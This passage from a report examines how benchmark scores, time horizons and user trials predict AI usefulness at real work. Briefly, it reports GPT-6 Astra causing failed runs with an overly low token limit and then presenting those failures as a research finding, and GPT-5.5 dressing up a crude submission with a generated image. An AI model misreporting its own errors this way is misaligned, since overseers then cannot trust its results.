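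Across eight benchmarks, this made the category estimates 2.7 to 11 times as efficient as estimates from the trustworthy grades alone. Zhang and colleagues also derive a version for deployment-weighted scores, but their experiments test only the category estimates.

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, learn the weights instead of taking them from a list of tasks. They start with models that people have ranked by preference and adjust the weight of each benchmark question until the weighted scores reproduce that ranking. They also check whether the weights rank new models correctly. Their data cover 4,576 models and six benchmarks. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the benchmark ranking and a ranking by helpfulness rose from 0.15 to 0.71. With a different measure of helpfulness, it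 rose from 0.04 to only 0.33.

A company would struggle to copy this method because it needed around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, although 20 models were enough when the researchers could pick the best ones with hindsight. The preferences came from reward models, which are AI systems trained to predict what people like, so the experiment doesn't show that the weights match what a particular group of users wants. A ranking also doesn't give a success rate, so the best model for legal work might still get most of it wrong.

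### Bounding the error from hidden differences

Two requests with the same label can differ in ways the label misses. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, from details in the text that disappear when software turns it into numbers. They limit the resulting error in much the same way as the sensitivity analyses for a missing effect modifier:

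|error| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The analyst can calculate σ, which measures how much results vary within the recorded categories, and ν, which rises as the weights become more uneven. The other three quantities describe the hidden traits, so the analyst has to choose plausible values for them. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in results that those traits explain, C_D² is the proportion by which they would increase the average squared weight, and ρ, which is at most 1, measures how closely their effects on the results and on the weights are related.

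For the company with a score of 58%, σ is about 0.39 and ν about 1.29. If C_Y² and C_D² are both 0.1 and ρ is 1, the error is at most 0.1 × 0.39 × 1.29, or about 5 percentage points, so the true score lies between 53% and 63%. If C_Y² and C_D² are both 0.3, the range is 43% to 73%. The bound also assumes overlap, so it covers kinds of text that are more or less common in real use than in the test, but not kinds that never appear in the test.

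### When users' requests change

Even correct weights go out of date. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the prompts by month, user group and place, and built 192 comparisons. In each one, they trained one copy of a small model on prompts from one setting and another copy on prompts matching the test setting. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then judged which copy better answered new prompts from the test setting.

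The copy trained elsewhere lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the difference was between groups of users. A model can lose most comparisons because its answers are consistently a little worse, so these figures don't measure how far accuracy fell. The base models, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B and Llama 3 8B, are much smaller and older than today's leading models. A large model trained on far more varied text probably loses less performance with a new group of users. The study is good evidence that prompts change across time, users and places, but it tells us little about how much the change hurts current models.

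AI may itself be changing the mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance work shifts as AI use grows, and that clients combine tasks in new ways. If clients stop paying for the jobs AI does well, the remaining jobs will be harder for AI than last year's, and a score weighted by last year's jobs will be too high.

### The Remote Labor Index

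The Remote Labor Index avoids the need for many of these corrections by testing AI agents on projects that clients paid for. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each project comes with the client's brief and files, and human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. The test has 240 projects in 23 fields, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the technology outlet 新智元.

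When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. According to Scale AI, which developed the index with the center, 45.6% of the failed submissions were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, including some empty folders. Manus earned $1,720 from projects worth more than $144,000, so weighting projects by price would cut its rate to about 1.2%.

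By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Scores improved a lot in thirteen months on work that nearly every agent failed at in 2025.

The test setup changed along with the models. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts. It allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 per project and the other two models $50. A company that gives an agent a plain chat window and a small budget shouldn't expect the same rate.

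The index also has its own mix of tasks, with a lot of 3D modelling, graphic design, video and audio, so an accounting firm can't read 41.3% as the share of its work that Fable 5.2 could do. The firm's rate could be higher or lower, since the center found that models finish some digital art and coding in minutes but can't transcribe music. People with easier work may barely notice the latest improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, sees Fable 5.2's advantage in difficult, complex and long tasks, and finds it no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, although its automation rate is about twice as high.

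Human grading makes the index expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match the overall human pass rate on earlier models, then applied it to two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.90. The scores were inflated partly because a proper check requires opening the files in professional software, which the judge does badly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model. Zhang and colleagues' correction should help, because it needs human grades on a random part of each new model's work and doesn't assume that the judge is equally lenient with every model.

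### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI came closer to a real target population by testing models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

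Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the output against the criteria they would apply to an employee. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the criteria on average. But Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the output, so 65% is not the share of tasks the models completed. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. This error would have made the study misleading even if GPT-6 Astra had met every other criterion.

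In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.2 a record 174. But on Epoch AI's own work, Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. None of the six models tested reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

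Since October, Fable's score on this work has risen by 17 points and Astra's hasn't changed, although both gained on the index. A buyer who relied on the index would have expected the two to be equally useful at Epoch AI. But the test is small. If it again had 11 tasks, and the gap between the models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, a 95% interval for the average gap would run from about 0 to 34 points. The result shows that models that tie on the index can differ a lot at one workplace. It is much weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general.

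These tasks aren't a random sample of Epoch AI's work either. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. If they had kept the task and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's October average would have been about 68%, with all tasks weighted equally. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for comparing new models, but it makes AI look less useful to the organisation than it is.

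### Tasks that are missing from the benchmark

Reweighting can correct for too much coding and too little legal work in a benchmark, provided that the benchmark has enough legal tasks and they resemble the real ones. If it has no legal tasks, reweighting can't account for legal work. Suppose a benchmark covers the kinds of task that make up 60% of a company's work, and a model scores 80% on them after reweighting. By Manski's bounds, the model's success rate on all the company's work is between 48%, if it fails every missing task, and 88%, if it succeeds at all of them. If the model does no better on the missing tasks than on the tested ones, the upper limit falls to 80%.

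Missing tasks are easy to overlook when they share a name with tested ones. The model's 90% coding score came from clearly specified exercises. If half of the company's coding requests are vague and the model handles only 60% of those, its real coding score is 75%. Its overall score is then 55%, not the 58% an analyst would get by applying the 90% score to all coding requests.

Testing the model on a small sample of the missing work improves the estimate more than refining the weights can. Suppose the company draws 30 jobs at random from the 40% that the benchmark leaves out, has its own staff grade the results, and finds that the model succeeds at 12. The estimate for all the work is then 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64%, plus or minus about 7 points because the sample is small. The earlier range was 48% to 88%. Epoch AI similarly argues for choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and repeating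 the test as models improve.

### What benchmark scores can still predict

Ordinary benchmarks are still useful. A model that is much better than another at mathematics is usually better at programming and answering science questions too. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra's scores for mathematics and software engineering, 170 and 164, are both close to its overall 166. The large gains on the index over the past year also came with large gains on the Remote Labor Index, even though its freelance projects look nothing like exam questions.

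These correlations are most useful for comparing models that are far apart in ability. Gutierrez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between the unweighted benchmarks and their main helpfulness ranking among models with at least 30 billion parameters. The correlation fell to 0.15 among models with at least 70 billion, though the margins of error overlap. School grades similarly predict much less about who will do best within a class of top students than across a whole school. Benchmarks therefore give a company good evidence that next year's model will do more of its work than last year's, but little help in choosing between two leading models.

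Benchmarks also cost less. At $150 per project, one run of a model through all 240 freelance projects could cost $36,000, not including the cost of paying human judges. A company can't repeat that for every release, but it can grade a model's work on 30 of its own jobs once, then watch the benchmarks and repeat the grading when scores have risen enough to suggest that the results would change.

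## From short tasks to long projects

Most benchmark tasks take a person minutes or hours, while much of a company's valuable work takes weeks. The 30 jobs a company grades for itself will probably be short too, because grading 30 month-long projects is too much work. METR's time horizon puts short and long tasks on one scale, and people often use it to predict how AI will do on projects longer than any METR has tested.

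### How METR estimates a time horizon

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined an AI model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

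METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. Contractors with about five years' experience attempt it with the same instructions as the AI agent, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time. The agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate p:

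p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR originally put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. These figures imply that β is about 0.8.

A 50% success rate can be an average over tasks with very different chances of success. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again only helps on the tasks with mixed results.

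### The latest horizons

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the first five estimates below, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the last.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
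| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between METR's two sets of estimates, mainly because METR changed the tasks. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The first five rows predate that correction.

The intervals widen towards the bottom because the suite has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. No task takes more than 30 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

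METR updated its evaluations in November (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks extend the range that the suite can measure, but a company's six-month project is still well beyond that range.

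### A constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent may have the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, with length measured in human time. To finish a two-hour task it then has to get through two one-hour stretches, so the probabilities multiply:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete 93% of tasks a tenth as long (72 minutes) but only 12.5% of tasks three times as long (36 hours). Its 80% horizon would be just under four hours (0.32 × 12), and its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes.

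The model also shows why dividing a project helps. The same agent would complete a 40-hour project in one go about 10% of the time. If a manager can split the project into 20 independent two-hour pieces, the agent completes each with 89% probability. If a reviewer also catches every failure and orders another attempt, the agent would need about 22 attempts to finish all 20 pieces. But many projects don't split this way, and METR excludes such divisible work from its long tasks. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

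GPT-5's results don't fit a constant failure rate. With a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, a constant rate would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but GPT-5's was 25 minutes. It failed more short tasks than a constant rate predicts, so its success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer.

One possible reason is that agents recover from errors more often as they get further into a task, perhaps because they have built up tests that expose their mistakes. Recovery at a steady rate would lengthen the horizon without changing the shape of the curve, because the failure rate would be the same at every step. For example, an agent that makes a mistake on 10% of steps completes a 20-step task 12% of the time if it never recovers, and 67% of the time if it repairs four out of five mistakes.

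The curve can also flatten without any recovery, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If a model has a one-hour horizon on half of all tasks and a ten-hour horizon on the other half, its combined horizon is about 2.6 hours. A constant failure rate would then predict 7% success on ten-hour tasks, but the model would actually succeed on 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length, so differences in difficulty probably explain much of its departure from a constant failure rate.

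Part of the departure may come from the logistic curve METR fits. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that a few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though none of its scores had gone down.

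### Beyond the longest task

Reading the curve past the longest tested task is extrapolation without overlap, like predicting AI's effect on newcomers from a trial that had only veterans. The table compares three curves with the same 50% horizon, and the last two also pass through GPT-5's 80% horizon. The falling-rate curve is a Weibull model, p = 0.5^((t/h)^κ), with κ = 0.67. A κ below 1 means that fatal errors become less likely as the task goes on.

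| Task length | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 86% | 87% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three times the horizon | 12.5% | 24% | 29% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 4% | 13% |

The falling-rate and logistic curves differ by about one percentage point on short tasks, but at ten times the horizon their predicted success rates differ by a factor of three. METR found that Weibull and logistic curves predicted results about equally well on groups of tasks left out of the fit, so its data give little reason to prefer either.

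Near the ceiling, a few tasks can change the estimate. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7 if METR uses only its private tasks, largely because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated times are probably shorter than estimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. METR's attempt to correct for this suggests that the best models' 50% horizons could be about 30% too high, but METR can't rule out anything from no error to 60%.

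### Gradual progress in the MIT study

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker relationship between task length and success. The team, from the research group MIT FutureTech, took more than 3,000 work tasks from a US government list of what people do in each occupation. Language models wrote a specific example of each task, and 41 models responded to these examples. Workers with experience of the job gave more than 17,000 ratings from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written the answers. An answer succeeded if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would find it minimally sufficient without edits.

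When tasks took ten times as long, success fell only from 60% to about 52%. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's earlier data, the slope relating success to task length was more than three times as steep. Frontier models' success rate on three-to-four-hour tasks rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% by the third quarter of 2025.

The slope determines how sudden progress looks to workers. A tenfold rise in the horizon would lift a task's success rate from 29% to 73% on METR's curve for GPT-5, but only from 52% to 60% on the MIT curve. Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a crashing wave and the flat one a rising tide. If the trend continues, they expect 80% to 95% success on most text tasks by 2029, though they consider this an upper bound.

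A flat curve also makes the time horizon unstable. In the MIT data, frontier models' 50% horizon reached about a week, but their 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes. Raising the required quality from minimally sufficient to average cut the mid-2024 horizon from about three hours to nine minutes. The study's doubling time of 3.8 months is similar to METR's, but when the curve is flat, a small improvement in the success rate lengthens the horizon a lot. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates.

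They suggest that the studies differ because METR tests software and research tasks with definite answers, while theirs cover a broad range of jobs. The subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because the slope in their computer and mathematical occupations is even flatter than the average. The answer format may matter more, since the models could write at most 700 words, even on tasks that workers said would take a week. One such task was to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. An AI system can describe a programme in 700 words without the long chain of dependent steps that a week of debugging requires. The workers also estimated the task lengths, and random errors in those estimates would flatten the slope.

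The MIT study is therefore better evidence about written answers to everyday requests, while METR's is better evidence about agents that must keep software working over many steps. Neither provides much evidence for a company that wants an agent to run a whole leadership programme.

### When people grade the work

METR grades the tasks in its main suite automatically, but code can pass automated tests and still be unacceptable to its maintainers. In a small METR comparison from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 real programming tasks, and none of its solutions was ready to merge.

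A larger comparison used SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. They objected to the quality of the code and to violations of the project's conventions. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also attributes this comparison to METR. The result probably overstates how much of the work is useless, because the agents couldn't revise their work in response to comments, as human contributors normally can.

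Even a moderate rejection rate shortens the horizon considerably. If maintainers accept two thirds of passing solutions, the agent needs a 75% pass rate for half of its attempts to end in accepted work. On GPT-5's original curve, that reduces the horizon from 137 minutes to about 36 minutes. If maintainers accept only half of passing solutions at every task length, the agent's rate of accepted work never rises above 50%, so it no longer has a 50% horizon.

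METR also rated its original tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model exceeded 30% success on the messier half. But Bloom and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on messier and tidier tasks. Messiness may therefore delay when AI can do a kind of work without slowing progress towards it.

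Company records cover some of what the test suite leaves out. Citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. A logistic curve with a 40-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope would predict about 89% success on a three-hour task. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models.

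Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons and finds METR-style estimates 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap is large even for a rough comparison, but Naam inferred the METR-style figures from other benchmark scores because METR hadn't measured them. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written. If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, this divides the 80% horizon by five or six but shortens the 50% horizon by only about a third. Impossible requests could therefore explain some of Naam's gap, but probably not all of it.

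### Merged today, maintained next year

Maintainers still review code within days, while a company has to keep that code working for years. A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used in place of a later one, as blood pressure is for strokes. For AI-written code, the surrogate might be the number of changes merged this month, and the later outcome might be the time those changes save over the next year, minus the hours spent on upkeep.

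The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for valid surrogates in 1989. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must predict the later outcome, and once the surrogate is known, the treatment must tell us nothing more about that outcome:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Here T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the later outcome. Merged changes fail this test if AI-written code needs more upkeep than other merged code.

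Suppose a team merges ten changes a month without AI. Over the next year, each change saves the company seven hours and needs two hours of upkeep, so the ten changes save a net 50 hours. With AI, the team merges 14 changes. If these were like the earlier ones, they would save a net 70 hours, but if each AI-written change needs six hours of upkeep, they save only 14. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that normally goes with a better outcome, yet makes the outcome itself worse. Here, AI increases the net savings only if upkeep stays below about 3.4 hours per change.

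Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. A large randomized trial in the late 1980s found that two of those drugs increased deaths.

Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early measurements into a surrogate index, the long-run outcome those measurements predict. The company would use old records to learn how merged changes, test coverage, reviewers' comments and early bug reports together predict a year's net savings. It would then randomize access to AI, take the same measurements after a month, and compare the predicted savings of the groups with and without access. Athey and colleagues tested the approach on a Californian job-training programme, where employment in the first year and a half predicted the effect over nine years fairly well.

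The index assumes that the early measurements together satisfy Prentice's criterion and that their relationship to the outcome in the old data also holds in the new data. The second assumption is doubtful for AI-written code. In the old records, every change had an author who understood it. An AI-written change can have equally good tests and few early bugs, yet take longer to repair because nobody on the team knows how it works. The company can check this assumption on AI-written code that is already a year old, although an older model wrote it. The rise in bugs and incidents among the 22,000 developers mentioned earlier is a reason to check before relying on merge counts.

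### Whether length is the right scale

Task length has the advantage of putting models from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to GPT-6 Astra on one understandable scale. The trend is also more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ. METR also found that giving every model the same slope predicted results on left-out tasks better than fitting a separate slope to each, so one number per model summarises performance on this suite well.

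If anything, forecasts based on past growth in the time horizon have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week exceeds that.

But multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI barely changed between two and 30 minutes, then rose almost steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Past doubling times won't show whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, among month-long tasks.

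Task length also doesn't measure how much judgment a task requires. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It seems reasonable to use task length to track progress within one kind of work, but unwise to apply a horizon measured on software to, say, management.

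A company can test this by splitting its own 30 graded jobs into those whose results a computer could have checked and those it couldn't, then seeing whether length still predicts failure within each group. Thirty jobs are too few for a precise curve, but if three-hour jobs fail as often as three-day ones, the company has a good reason not to plan around a time horizon.

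## From a model's own score to what its users achieve

A time horizon measures what an AI agent can finish by itself, but most people use AI by describing a problem, reading the reply and deciding what to do. They succeed only if they ask well, the model answers correctly, and they recognize the right answer and can carry it out. A benchmark usually tests only whether the model answers correctly, often on a question that an expert wrote.

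### A chain of probabilities

If every step has to work, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(ask well) × P(correct answer) × P(recognize it) × P(carry it out)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have worked. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users give it enough information, it answers 95% of those users correctly, 60% of the users who get a correct answer recognize it, and 80% of those can act on it. Then 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 32% of all users succeed. A model that never made a mistake would raise this to only 34%. An interface that got 90% of users to give enough information would raise it to 41%.

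Researchers can't always measure the two steps in separate studies and multiply the success rates, because people who ask well may also be good at recognizing answers. Suppose half of users manage each step 90% of the time and the other half manage each step 50% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 70%, and multiplying the two averages gives 49%, but the share of users who manage both steps is (81% + 25%) / 2 = 53%.

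People can also succeed without the AI's help, and they might have succeeded with a search engine. The mediator formula used earlier for delegation allows for this. Let M be 1 if the right answer appears in the conversation and 0 if it doesn't:

P(Y | do(AI)) = Σₘ P(Y | do(AI), m) · P(m | do(AI))

If the right answer appears in 70% of conversations, and users succeed 50% of the time when it does and 10% when it doesn't, their overall success rate is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. If 45% of the same users would have succeeded with a search engine, the model's uplift over search is −7 percentage points, even though it usually gave the right answer.

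As with delegation, the 50% may partly reflect which users get a right answer, since people who explain their problem clearly may also be better at using the reply.

### The medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial that measured several parts of this chain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. 1,298 people in the UK worked through up to two scenarios each, as though they had fallen ill at home.

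Each person was randomly assigned to a control group or to one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with AI, but its odds of naming a relevant condition (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%.

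The transcripts show where the correct answers got lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full text | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when the models had the full text. Command R+ scored lowest on its own but highest in conversation. The margins of error are about six points, so the ranking in conversation is uncertain, but the models' scores on their own clearly did not predict it.

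The loss after that was larger. At most about half of the participants whose conversation included a relevant condition named one. Choosing was difficult because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

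Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was rightly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. These conversations show how failures can happen, but the sample is too small to estimate how often they do.

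Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' success rates, and scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to success rates below 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

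The participants weren't ill and were paid £2.25, so they may have taken less care than someone with chest pain would. But they were also given a written description of the symptoms, which real patients don't get. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

### Newer models and better questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a lot since. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on their own, without users, on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended exactly the right level of care in 77.3% of its answers, compared with 64.7% for GPT-4o in the earlier trial, although the two studies used different questions.

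More knowledgeable models would have helped participants name conditions only slightly more often. If the models had scored 100% instead of 94.9%, and nothing else had changed, the participants' success rate would have risen from about 34% to 36%. A newer model could still help much more if it asked about symptoms users had left out or explained its advice better.

The best check would be to repeat the trial with current models. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, has a similar design but is much larger, with 6,360 people enrolled. It compared an AI chatbot with internet search and finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have appeared.

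A Google study suggests that chatbots diagnose users more accurately when they draw out more information first. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people who described their own symptoms in the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, either by asking standard medical questions or by choosing their own, and were about 28% more accurate on average. The right diagnosis was among the top five in 78% of lists with standard questions and 72% with the chatbot's own, a difference that could be due to chance.

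That is good evidence that better questions lead to better answers from the model. But the study scored the chatbot's list, not what people understood or did afterwards. Every group had AI, so the study can't show whether people did better than they would have with a search engine. It also could measure accuracy only for people who reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other professional. Google's chatbot was more accurate than clinicians who read the same conversations, but those clinicians couldn't ask questions themselves.

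Users' difficulty in recognizing a good answer may be harder to fix. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated several models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians rated some models clearly better than others, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. Laypeople also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Fifteen raters is a very small sample, but the pattern fits the medical trial, where participants chose poorly among the models' suggestions.

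Doctors have some of the same trouble. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did modestly better than those without, but worse than leading models alone. Those who used it exchanged messages with it only 1.8 times on average, and often left out its good recommendations. Including all of its recommendations would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's in the same conversations, so the physicians must have known things that GPT-5.4 missed.

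Accepting every AI recommendation is still risky. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when visual explanations were provided. The same paper cites reviews from 2026 in which clinicians with AI did better on average than clinicians without it, though the size of the gain varied between models, study designs and types of case. The poor result for laypeople in 2024 therefore doesn't generalize to everyone who uses AI.

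### Biology on a computer

In biology, we can compare three kinds of test, all with models from around 2025. The first is a question benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for practical help with difficult laboratory problems. The leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

The second kind of test lets novices use the models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of problems to solve on a computer. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems.

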